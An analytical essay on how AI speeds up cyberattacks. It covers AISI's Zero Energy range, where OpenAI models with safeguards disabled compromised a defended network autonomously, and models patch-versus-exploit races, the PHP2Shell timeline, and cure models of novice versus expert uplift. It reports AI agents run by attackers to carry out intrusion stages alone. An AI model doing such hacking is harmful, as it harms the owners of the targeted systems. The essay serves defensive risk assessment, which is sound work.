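AI models have soon become able to hack harder targets. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, the most difficult cyber range it has built. An earlier range simulated a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing,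 building and securing it. Three OpenAI models then attempted it without human help.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, which separates it from the other two models. Success counts don't separate those two from each other, because with so few runs the 95% intervals for their success rates are 72% to 100% and 74% to 100%. Their times differ clearly, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median shorter by a factor of 2.8. Its median cost was also lower, by a factor of 2.6. No time ratio can be calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol because all of its times are censored.

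EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. This is ordinary censoring, and it makes little difference to the median. Whenever the fault occurred, the Kaplan-Meier curve first falls to one half or below at the sixth success, which is also the median of the 11 completed runs.

Headlines mostly cited the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. An attacker who wanted to count on a time near the fastest would have to start about a dozen attempts at once and stop them all when one succeeded. If all 12 cost the same per hour, the total would be around $600, which is still cheap but 12 times the cost in the headlines.

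The times were measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Without it, the model might have needed longer. If the older model didn't have the same head start, part of the 2.8-fold difference would come from the error.

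AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Making the next network harder to break into would cause some attacks to fail again for a while. Sperisen and colleagues instead recommend adding defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Detection would then end some attacks, and researchers would have to treat it as a competing event, as they would treat quitting in a trial with people. A slow, quiet attack could then succeed more often than a fast one that sets off alarms.

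## When does a faster attack beat the patch?

A practice target stays the same while an attacker works on it, but the owners of real systems install fixes. A system with a known flaw is therefore exposed if attackers have a working exploit before the owner installs the patch. Both times are uncertain. If AI halves the time attackers need, the effect on risk depends on how long the owner takes to patch.

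### The patch curve

The patch curve, U(t), is the share of affected systems still unpatched t days after the vendor releases a fix. It is a survival curve in which the event is the installation of the patch. Systems still unpatched when the data end are right-censored. If an exploit arrives on day x, the share of systems exposed to it is U(x).

The simplest patch curve has a constant patching rate, which means that owners fix the same fraction of the remaining systems each day. If half of all systems have the patch after m days, then

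U(t) = 2^(−t/m).

The table shows the unpatched share for a slow group of owners and a fast one, depending on how long attackers need to build an exploit after the patch comes out.

| Time to build the exploit | Unpatched, if the median patch takes 87 days | Unpatched, if it takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 89% | 4% |
| 7 days | 95% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 99.9% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 99.9% | 98% |

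Cutting the attack time from 14 days to seven exposes five times as many systems in the group that patches quickly. In the slow group, it adds only about five percentage points to the share exposed, because most of those systems are still unpatched on day 14. Cutting the time from four hours to two changes little in either group, because hardly any systems are patched within four hours.

Under this curve, halving the exploit time changes the unpatched share from U to √U. The increase is largest, at 25 percentage points, when the exploit time falls from twice the median patch time to the median. Speed therefore matters most when the attack and the patch take similar lengths of time. More generally, making the exploit φ times faster changes the unpatched share to U^(1/φ). Cutting the exploit time from 14 days to 1.4 days raises the unpatched share from 4% to 72% in the fast-patching group and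 from 89% to 99% in the slow-patching group.

In the table, the exploit time is known. If it is uncertain, the chance that a system is exposed is the average of U over the possible exploit times. When the exploit also arrives at a constant rate, with a median of a days, this average is m/(a + m). Cutting a from 14 days to seven then raises exposure in the fast group from 18% to 30%, where the table shows a rise from 4% to 20%. Speed matters less under uncertainty because some exploits would have come early even without AI.

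A faster exploit also leaves systems exposed for longer, which a count of exposed systems doesn't show. In the slow group, the average system is exposed for 112 days if the exploit arrives on day 14 and about 118 days if it arrives on day 7. In the fast group, the average rises from 0.2 days to 0.9. The slow group gains more days of exposure, but the increase is small compared with the 112 days it already had.

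Assuming a constant patching rate simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong. Some organisations install updates automatically and others neglect them for months, so the rate falls over time, just as the hazard can fall in a trial of people with mixed ability. Suppose 40% of systems have a median patch time of three days and the other 60% have a median of about 11 months. The overall median is still 87 days, but the unpatched share is 67% on day 7 and 60% on day 14, well below the 95% and 89% in the table. A median of three months is therefore a poor guide to the first two weeks, when a faster attack could make a difference.

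### Why an average time-to-exploit can be negative

Time-to-exploit is the time from the public disclosure of a flaw, or the release of its patch, to the first known attack that uses the flaw. It is negative when the attack comes first.

A single very early attack can make the mean time-to-exploit negative even when attackers exploit most flaws only after the patch. In an invented example with five flaws, attackers first exploit one flaw 50 days before its patch, another three days before, and the other three one, five and 12 days after. The mean time-to-exploit is −7 days, or seven days before the patch, while the median is one day after it.

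A reader's comment under *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the same mean time-to-exploit, −7 days, from M-Trends, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant. That mean could describe a year like the invented one, in which defenders had some time to patch most of the flaws, or a year in which attackers exploited every flaw exactly a week before its patch, leaving defenders no time.

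The mean can also fall without anyone getting faster at turning patches into exploits. Adding a sixth flaw that attackers used 60 days before its patch would lower the mean from −7 to about −16 days, with the other five unchanged. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked yet.

For the same reasons, putting the mean time-to-exploit into a patch curve gives the wrong exposure. The mean of −7 days implies 100% exposure, because every system is unpatched a week before the patch exists. Calculating exposure for each of the five invented flaws and then averaging gives 63%, assuming a median patch time of three days.

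### What the 2026 figures measure

Several widely quoted figures from 2026 measure different time intervals. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports patch times from the credit-rating firm Moody's. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) covers Microsoft's Digital Defense Report, and *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers research by the security company CrowdStrike. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports figures from Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard.

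| Publisher | Figure | What it times |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Median of 87 days for exploited flaws, 107 days for others | From disclosure until organisations fix the flaw |
| Microsoft | Median under 24 hours | From discovery until a working exploit, or until an attack |
| CrowdStrike | 91% within 48 hours | Until the first attack, for flaws with public demonstration code |
| Zero Day Clock | Average of one day, down from a week in 2025 | From disclosure until a confirmed attack |

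Only the Moody's figure describes defenders. It uses February 2026 data from Bitsight, a security-ratings company, on flaws disclosed in the previous two years. Moody's cautions that both attack and patch times may have changed since then. The 20-day difference in patch times between exploited and other flaws suggests that owners hurry when they hear of attacks. If so, attack and patch times are not independent, because a faster exploit can lead owners to patch sooner. But exploited flaws may be patched sooner for other reasons, such as being in products that are easier to update.

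Microsoft's median is hard to use because its endpoint is unclear. Blake describes it in one place as the time to "weaponization" and in another as the time to active exploitation, and a working exploit may exist for weeks before anyone uses it. The median is also measured from discovery, which can come long before disclosure, so it can't be placed on a patch curve without knowing the time between the two.

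CrowdStrike's percentage covers flaws with published demonstration code, and in the fastest case an attack began 35 minutes after the code appeared. Attackers in these cases could copy much of the work. In one case, a tool meant to help defenders detect a flaw needed only a minor change to become an exploit. The percentage seems to cover only flaws that CrowdStrike saw attackers use, so it doesn't measure what share of all published code leads to an attack within two days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both sell security products, and alarming times help sales, so there is reason to ask which cases they counted.

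Taken at face value, these figures suggest that even faster exploits would help attackers little against owners who patch slowly. If an exploit arrives two days after disclosure and the median patch takes 87 days, about 98% of systems are still unpatched. An instant exploit would add less than two percentage points. Zero Day Clock predicts that the average time-to-exploit will fall to one minute in 2027. A drop from one day to one minute would raise the share of systems still unpatched when the exploit arrives from 99% to 100% where the median patch takes 87 days, and from 79% to 100% where it takes three days.

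### Two races in 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that, under the right conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history of the fix. The attack times come from companies that run honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Amazon's account and some later reports. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) give those companies' own timings.

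| Date (UTC) | Event | Time from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds first signs of one flaw, with no known way to exploit it | – |
| 11 August 2026 | Security firm Calif reports a way to exploit it, and OpenAI reports the same cause | 71 days before |
| 17 October | Amazon's honeypots record an attempt | 4 days before |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers begin to circulate online | 23 hours before |
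| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's honeypots record a request that resembles an attack | 16 hours before |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise sees its first related activity | 5 hours before |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the patches | – |
| 24 October | Date of evidence that an attack succeeded on another researcher's honeypots | 3 days after |
| 25 October | The firm Dream finds traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers | 4 days after, at the latest |
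| 28 October, 05:14 | An attack first succeeds on GreyNoise's honeypots | 6.6 days after |

The time-to-exploit could be −4 days or several days after the patch, depending on whether the event is an attempted or a successful exploit. Amazon said it was unclear whether the early attempts would have worked on real systems. OffSeq's honeypots couldn't settle this either, because they can record an attempt but can't be broken into. Coker gives another figure from Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec, who put the first reported attempts 19 minutes after disclosure.

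Attempts multiplied once the details were public. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Few succeeded. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts on its sensors and two successes, both from the same address. On 22 October, the company behind Wordfence, a firewall that protects more than five million websites, had not confirmed any break-ins.

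Tsai quotes one explanation, that the exploit worked on dedicated test machines but much less well on real servers, where other visitors' requests interfere. The attackers had reached their targets in time, but most seem to have lacked an exploit that worked reliably on real servers. Some attackers did better. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls in four countries, apparently in the same campaign for which Dream later gave a figure of 25 servers. Dream described the campaign as AI-assisted, but that doesn't show how much time AI saved.

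Owners could also protect a site without the patch by taking it offline, since it can't be attacked while it is down. Companies and governments did this with hundreds of websites on the day of the release, Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The hosting company DreamHost announced that it had patched its entire network. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes slower operators, who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and whether it had installed. Many servers were running outdated versions, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Even so, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass break-ins was largely averted.

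Installing the PHP2Shell patch didn't end the danger, because the fix was incomplete and PHP had to repair it in November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches, and its fix was still on the way on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Its patch curve stayed at 100% for those four weeks, so an attacker who needed 14 days and one who needed seven would both have found every affected system unpatched.

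An earlier 2026 flaw, in the web-hosting software cPanel, had a longer secret phase. Field notes by the security site rfxn date the first quiet probing to 11 April, 17 days before the vendor disclosed the flaw. Attacks surged for 72 hours after someone published demonstration code. The time-to-exploit was about −17 days if the probing counts as an attack, but the surge came only after disclosure. Owners who weren't among the early targets could probably still have patched in time on the day of disclosure. The race model requires the time of the first attack on a particular system, and the time of the first attack on anyone is a poor substitute for it.

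### The race against detection

An attacker who gets in before the patch still has to reach the objective before somebody stops the attack. The usual model for this is time-based security, which Winn Schwartau introduced in 1999. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, define its three quantities. Protection time, P, is how long the attacker needs to succeed, so it is the same as time-to-compromise. Detection time, D, is how long the defender takes to notice, and reaction time, R, is how long the defender then takes to restore a safe state. The defence holds if

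P > D + R,

with all three measured on the same clock and detection counted from the start of the attack.

When the attack time is uncertain, the defender's chance of winning is the value of the attacker's survival curve at D + R, so a trial's survival curve can be used directly in this model. The next table uses the earlier example, in which 20% of attackers without AI succeed within eight hours at a constant hazard, and AI doubles that hazard. It assumes that attackers work around the clock.

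| Detection plus response | Attackers who succeed without AI | Attackers who succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3% | 5% |
| 28 hours | 54% | 79% |
| 10 days | 99.9% | 100% |

As with patches, speed matters most when the two times are similar. A defender who needs ten days loses either way.

The middle row corresponds to a real case from September 2026, when an attacker used AI agents against DIVD, a Dutch institute that reports security flaws. According to Symantec's analysis, which Coker reports, the attack was detected within 19 minutes, but the response began only after 19 hours and containment took nine more. Faster detection could have saved at most 19 minutes of those 28 hours.

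In AISI's tests on the Zero Energy range, the median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Defenders as slow as DIVD's, at 28 hours, would have stopped the older model's median run before it succeeded, but the newer model's would have finished about half a day before they acted. The comparison is only illustrative, because the range had no defenders.

Data on real detection times are scarce. Farhang and Grossklags found 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software in a public database, but only 150 had an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, but a few very late discoveries raise that figure, and a third of the 150 incidents were discovered within 60 days. Only five of the 1,795 incidents had an exact time for the data theft, which took between two days and two months. In the four of these with an exact discovery time,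 the thief finished before anyone noticed. Against defenders that slow, using AI to cut a theft from two days to two hours would not have changed the outcome.

### Is speed the quantity that matters most?

Amazon argues that companies which allow themselves seven or 30 days to fix critical flaws are assuming a delay that attackers no longer give them, and that patch deadlines should be measured in hours. In Stevens (2026), *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*, Daniel Shechter similarly said that attackers have cut the time from first reconnaissance to taking over a company from weeks to four hours. He is a weak source for this number because his company, Miggo, sells tools that block attacks until a patch is ready. If the number is right, though, many attacks that used to take well over 28 hours would now take well under that.

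The advice to patch within hours is sound, even though attackers' speed may not be the main source of risk today. Where the median patch takes 87 days, slow patching explains nearly all of the exposure. Cutting that median to three days would reduce the share of systems exposed to an exploit that arrives after seven days from 95% to 20%. Slowing attackers back to 14 days would reduce it only to 89%. Attackers' speed matters more as owners patch faster. If the median patch took six hours, cutting the exploit time from 12 hours to six would double the exposed share from 25% to 50%.

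A faster method of turning patches into exploits doesn't help an attacker who strikes before the patch is released, when every affected system is still unpatched. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework built for that purpose. Such a tool matters for owners who patch within days or weeks, but not in cases like the one in AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*, in which Amazon's honeypots recorded attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw before its disclosure.

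Finding flaws faster can still help an attacker before the patch is released, particularly after a leak. Schneier quotes a software maintainer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. An attacker with that ability can start work at the first rumour. With PHP2Shell, 23 hours passed between the leak and the release, so an attacker who needed 20 hours could have struck before the patch was out, but one who needed 40 could not. In its notice, quoted in Redmond (2026), *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, PHP reserved the right to release earlier if details became public. An earlier release would have given attackers less time, but it was possible only if the fix was ready.

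Steps other than building the exploit can also limit an attack's speed. If attackers need 14 days to build an exploit and another 30 to reach a particular system on their list of targets, halving the building time with AI cuts the total from 44 days to 37. A time ratio of 2 for building becomes 1.2 for the whole attack, and with a median patch time of 87 days, the share of systems still exposed rises from 70% to 74%. Moody's names high computing costs and restricted access to the best models as current limits on large AI-run campaigns, and expects both to be temporary. When working exploit code is already public, building time is close to zero for everyone, so AI can save little of it.

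Defenders can also use AI. Under the constant-rate curve, the exposed share depends only on the exploit time divided by the median patch time, so if AI halves both, the share stays the same and systems are exposed for half as long. But it is far from certain that both will shrink together. The PHP Foundation uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person works on every patch. AI-assisted research has also increased its workload. Between 1 July and mid-October, its security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The hardest part of the PHP2Shell fix was choosing between competing repairs, each of which risked breaking other software. The team required consensus, and the work stalled for months over a disagreement that faster coding wouldn't have resolved.

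### What a trial can contribute

These models can use a trial's time ratio, φ, to replace t with t/φ, but only for the step the trial measured. They also need a baseline in hours or days, because a ratio of 2 could mean a cut from 14 days to seven or from four hours to two. All times must be elapsed times.

Exposure estimates also have to reflect the uncertainty in the time ratio. In RAND's trial, the ratio for novices who finished was 2.2, with a 95% interval that runs from 1 or below to at least 4.8. If an exploit would otherwise take 14 days and the median patch time is three days, a ratio of 2.2 raises exposure from 4% to 23%. A ratio of 1 leaves it at 4%, and a ratio of 4.8 raises it to 51%. With a median patch time of 87 days, exposure ranges only from 89% to 98% across the same ratios. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since RAND's participants attacked practice targets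 and didn't build exploits from new patches.

A laboratory ratio does not show when attackers learn of a flaw, how quickly owners patch, or whether an exploit that works on a quiet test machine will work on a busy server. It also does not show when the first exploit will appear anywhere, because that depends on the fastest of many attackers working at the same time.

A full survival curve is more useful than a ratio because it includes the attackers who never succeed. Suppose ten attackers start when a patch comes out. Six build an exploit, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 days, and four never do. Each of the six gets a score equal to the share of owners who haven't yet patched when the exploit is ready, and the other four get zero. The average of the ten scores is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets an exploit before a randomly chosen owner patches.

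| | Median patch takes 3 days | Median patch takes 87 days |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 24% | 58% |
| AI halves the time of the six who succeed | 36% | 59% |
| AI lets two more people succeed, on day 13 | 25% | 76% |

Faster attackers are a greater danger than additional slow ones when owners patch quickly. When owners patch slowly, halving every attacker's time-to-compromise raises the chance of a compromise before the patch by one percentage point, while adding two slow attackers raises it by 18.

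## Why are faster experts and newly able novices different threats?

AI can raise the number of people who break into a target within eight hours in two ways. It can speed up people who would have succeeded anyway with more time, which makes their attacks happen sooner. It can also enable people who would never have succeeded, which adds attackers. This second effect raises the able share, which is the share of people who would reach the objective if given unlimited time.

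### The mixture cure model

Cancer researchers had the same problem around 1950. Some patients relapse late and others never relapse, and on the day a study ends both kinds are simply well. The standard tool for separating them is the mixture cure model, which Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₀(t).

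In a hacking trial, p is the able share and S₀ is the survival curve of the able people alone. S₀ falls to zero because all of them succeed in the end. The curve for everyone levels off at 1 − p, the share who never will. (In medicine the people who never have the event are the lucky ones, hence "cure". Here they are the people who can't break in.)

If AI raises the able share from p to p_AI and makes able people φ times as fast, the AI arm's curve is

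S_AI(t) = (1 − p_AI) + p_AI × S₀(φt).

Cancer researchers call the corresponding effects of a treatment "curative" and "life-prolonging". Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026) estimate both in *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*, using a logistic regression for who is cured and a Cox model for how soon the others have the event. The two parts can use different patient characteristics, and in their simulations, putting every characteristic in both parts made the estimates less precise. A hacking trial still has to include AI access in both parts, because the question is which of them it affects.

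φ still isn't AI's effect on any one person, because some of the able people in the AI arm are able only because of AI. A comparison of finishers alone has the same problem.

### One result with two explanations

Suppose AI raises the share of people who succeed within eight hours from 30% to 50%. In one version, everyone is able to succeed eventually, the hazard is constant, and AI only makes people faster, by a factor of about 1.9. In the other, AI only raises the share of people who are able to succeed, from 30% to 50%, and all of them finish within eight hours. The control arm's curve is the same in both versions until hour 8.

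| Time allowed | Speed only: control arm | Speed only: AI arm | Able share only: control arm | Able share only: AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16% | 29% | 16% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 51% | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 83% | 97% | 30% | 50% |

If AI only makes people faster, nearly everyone succeeds by hour 40, with or without it. If AI only increases the share of people who can succeed at all, half of those with AI and 70% of those without it never succeed.

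An eight-hour trial would show almost none of this, because the AI arm's success rates in the two versions never differ by more than about two percentage points in that time. Telling the versions apart at hour 4 would take several thousand participants, even if the control arm's curve were known exactly.

Intermediate cases fit the data equally well. If half of the control arm could eventually succeed and 60% of those people finish within eight hours, the success rate is again 30%. Without assumptions about how many people would finish after the session limit, the share who could eventually succeed may be anywhere from 30% to 100% in the control arm and from 50% to 100% in the AI arm, because slow people and unable people have identical records at the limit.

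### What longer follow-up can settle

The easiest remedy is to invite back some of the people who ran out of time for another day. In a second eight-hour session, 30% of the unfinished control participants would succeed in the speed-only version, compared with none in the other version. If ten came back, the chance of at least one success in the speed-only version would be 97%, so ten people could nearly settle a question that thousands could not settle in one day. However, participants could read up on the problem overnight, and the organisers would have to restore each person's target to the state they left it in.

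Real results will usually lie between these extremes, and estimating the able share then requires a study long enough for nearly all the able people to finish. If their hazard is constant, 95% of them finish within 4.3 times their median time, so a target with a median of four hours needs about 17 hours of follow-up. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that the usual tests of whether a study ran long enough don't show how much longer it should have run.

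One of these tests needs only a list of times. Researchers measure the time between the last event and the end of the study, then count the events in a period of equal length just before the last event. Ten or more are significant evidence, at the 5% level, that the study was long enough. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply the test to 261 leukaemia patients followed for up to 7.3 years. The last event came after 4.6 years, and the 2.7 years before it contained 19 events, well above the threshold. The curve had levelled off with about a third of patients still free of relapse and other events. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling.

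Small uplift trials will often fail this test whatever their results. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, nine people completed the core tasks, which would have been too few even if all nine had finished in the right time period.

A study can also pass the tests for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up and still mislead. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 people who would all have the event eventually, with a hazard that rose and fell in waves, and ended follow-up during a lull. The data passed both tests, but the cure model estimated that more than half of the people would never have the event. Extending follow-up to the next lull reduced the estimate to about a quarter, though the true share was zero.

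Their hazard was deliberately contrived, but hacking targets could easily produce lulls in successes. Suppose a target has a quick route that takes up to three hours and a long one that takes at least ten. Nobody succeeds between hours 3 and 10, so the success curve in an eight-hour trial is flat for the last five hours, and everyone on the long route appears unable to break in.

Putter and Andersen also object to estimating what happens at infinity when other events intervene. In their data on 1,406 leukaemia patients, older patients more often died before they could relapse, which made them look, if anything, more likely to be cured in a cure model. Quitting has a similar effect in a hacking trial, since the people left at the plateau may include some who gave up as well as some who couldn't have succeeded. In practice, success within a stated time, such as 40 hours of work, is a better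 outcome than the able share because it is observable and researchers can choose the time to match the patience of the attackers they are worried about.

### From a trial result to a number of attacks

Estimating the risk from either effect also requires knowing how many attackers there are and what they do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment must consider threat actors' behaviour and the potential impact as well as the model's capabilities. The following calculation uses invented numbers of attackers and attacks to show how much these factors can matter.

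Suppose 1,000 experts each run ten operations a year, and half the time in each operation is hands-on hacking. The rest goes to choosing victims, waiting, negotiating and moving money. If AI makes the hands-on work 1.4 times as fast, each operation takes 0.5 + 0.5/1.4, or 0.857, of its former time. Each expert can then run 17% more operations, which adds about 1,700 a year to the original 10,000.

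Suppose there are also 20,000 novices who each attack one easy target a year. If AI raises their success rate by 18 percentage points, they succeed 3,600 more times a year.

The ratio of 1.4 and the 18-point gain come from RAND's chatbot trial, where the ratio was not statistically significant. A ratio of 1 would add no expert operations, and a ratio of 2 would add 3,300. If half of RAND's participants were novices, the standard error of the 18-point gain could be as high as 11 points, so the novices' figure could plausibly be anything from zero to about 8,000.

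The order of the two groups also depends on the invented figures.

| Change to the assumptions | Extra expert operations | Extra novice successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700 | 3,600 |
| The whole cycle is hands-on work | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| AI makes the hands-on work three times as fast | 5,000 | 3,600 |
| There are 5,000 novices | 1,700 | 900 |
| Each novice attacks five easy targets a year | 1,700 | 18,000 |

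AI can't speed up half of the experts' cycle, so even instant hacking could only double their output. The damage per attack may matter more than any row of the table, because the novices succeed against easy targets while experts can choose valuable ones. If one expert operation does more than 2.2 times the harm of one novice success, the experts add more harm than the novices even under the starting assumptions. If only half of the experts' operations succeed, the break-even point rises to 4.3 times.

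The calculation also depends on whether AI made the novices faster or made more of them able to succeed. In the earlier example, where AI raised eight-hour success from 30% to 50%, 20,000 novices who stop after eight hours would have 4,000 more successes either way. Over 40 hours, AI would add 4,000 successes if it made more of them able to succeed, but only about 2,700 if it made them faster. If they never gave up, the extra speed would make their successes come earlier without adding any.

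### The race to be first

When a patch comes out, the danger begins when the first attacker has a working exploit. If n attackers work independently and each has the survival curve S(t), the chance that none of them has succeeded by time t is S(t)ⁿ. If each has a 1% chance of building an exploit within a day, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten attackers, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

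At a constant hazard, doubling every attacker's speed has the same effect on the time to the first success as doubling the number of attackers. With 100 attackers, either change raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 87%.

This equivalence fails when newcomers have something to learn first. If every novice needs three days to learn the technique, no number of novices can produce an exploit before day 3, and an expert who needs one day always finishes first. Making that expert faster brings the first attack earlier, but adding another 10,000 novices doesn't change its timing. Novices can produce the first exploit only if AI cuts their total time, including learning, below the expert's.

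Novices can do most of the damage even if they arrive late. An expert may use a new exploit on just a few valuable targets, so a small company may only need to patch before novices start attacking on day 3. In that case, patching on day 2 is soon enough, however fast the expert was.

The formula also assumes that the attackers are independent. As with parallel agents, a thousand people who rely on the same AI model amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

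### Does AI level skills or multiply expertise?

Researchers and companies disagree about which attackers gain more from AI. Some argue that novices do, because AI supplies knowledge they lack and experts already have. Others argue that experts do, because only skilled people can direct AI well and notice its mistakes.

The evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts comes mainly from trials with chatbots. In RAND's trial, novices gained more than technical participants, and in the reverse-engineering study by Basque and colleagues, AI brought novices roughly level with experts, who gained little. Aguirre and colleagues describe their own evidence for larger gains among novices as limited. A ceiling effect may explain part of novices' larger gains, since people who already succeed at an easy task can't improve their success rate by much.

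The evidence that AI multiplies existing skill comes mostly from NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest in which the speed advantage of teams using AI was greatest among elite teams. Hack The Box concludes that AI lets people apply strong expertise faster. The teams chose whether to use AI, so the contest provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial would.

NeuroGrid's results also contain evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger teams, since the AI teams' advantage in solve rate was smallest among the top teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges. The slower solve times of the lower-performing AI teams are consistent with this, because teams that can solve a challenge only with AI will probably be among the slowest to solve it.

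Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. An expert who would eventually break into nearly every practice target can gain only speed, while a novice who would break into none has no unaided time to improve on and can gain only ability. The mid-level participants in NeuroGrid had the largest advantage from AI, 3.89 times, on challenges of medium difficulty. A change in the share of people able to solve a challenge should be easiest to see at that level, because nearly everyone can solve the easy challenges and hardly anyone can solve the hardest.

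How much AI helps experts also depends on the task. Help Net Security reports that elite teams with and without AI performed almost equally well in NeuroGrid's coding and reverse-engineering challenges. This agrees with the small gains for experts in the study by Basque and colleagues, and is a reason to doubt that AI greatly improves every kind of expert work.

### What agents do to the distinction

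When an agent completes the whole attack, nearly everyone who can start the agent is able to succeed, and they all take about the same time. This happened when RAND reran its challenges with Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to need code prepared by more skilled programmers, even to exploit known flaws, but an agent can now write and run that code on demand. They consider it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

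Expertise could still matter on targets that an agent can't compromise alone, and in the work surrounding an attack. The best evidence from real attackers is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation.

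The highest-scoring attackers used AI for live work inside networks they had already entered, not only for preparation. The one with the maximum score, a group that ran an espionage campaign, did not use a wider range of techniques than many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out many stages of the attack by itself. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

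This partly supports levelling, since low-skilled and mid-skilled attackers also moved into live operations during the year. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. But building software to direct agents is a separate skill, and people who have it multiply their output. The scores also measure how concerning an account's activity was, not whether its attacks succeeded. The data exclude attackers Anthropic never caught.

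CNAS (2025), a US think tank, warned that the rising cost of running the most capable models could favour well-resourced attackers, who can concentrate on valuable targets. Cost was hardly a barrier in the tests that RAND and AISI ran in 2026, but it would matter more for attacks that need thousands of attempts.

*The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that some low-skilled criminals have already developed and sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Such sales also turn the buyers into attackers, but the buyers may never use an AI model themselves, and an uplift trial would not count them.

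### Which defences answer which threat

System owners need to patch and detect attacks sooner when experts get faster. Experts can get into well-run systems, so the outcome depends on whether the owners act before the experts finish.

Basic hygiene does more against newly able novices. It means installing available patches, requiring a second proof of identity at login and closing unused services. These measures remove the easy targets that the novices' 3,600 extra successes depended on. The Forum considers small and under-resourced operators of critical services particularly exposed, and they are also the least likely to have the staff for this work.

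Safeguards in AI models also have more effect on novices. If safeguards took AI away from everyone in the starting example, experts would still run 10,000 of their 11,700 operations, a cut of 14%, while novices would lose all 3,600 of their extra successes. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities.

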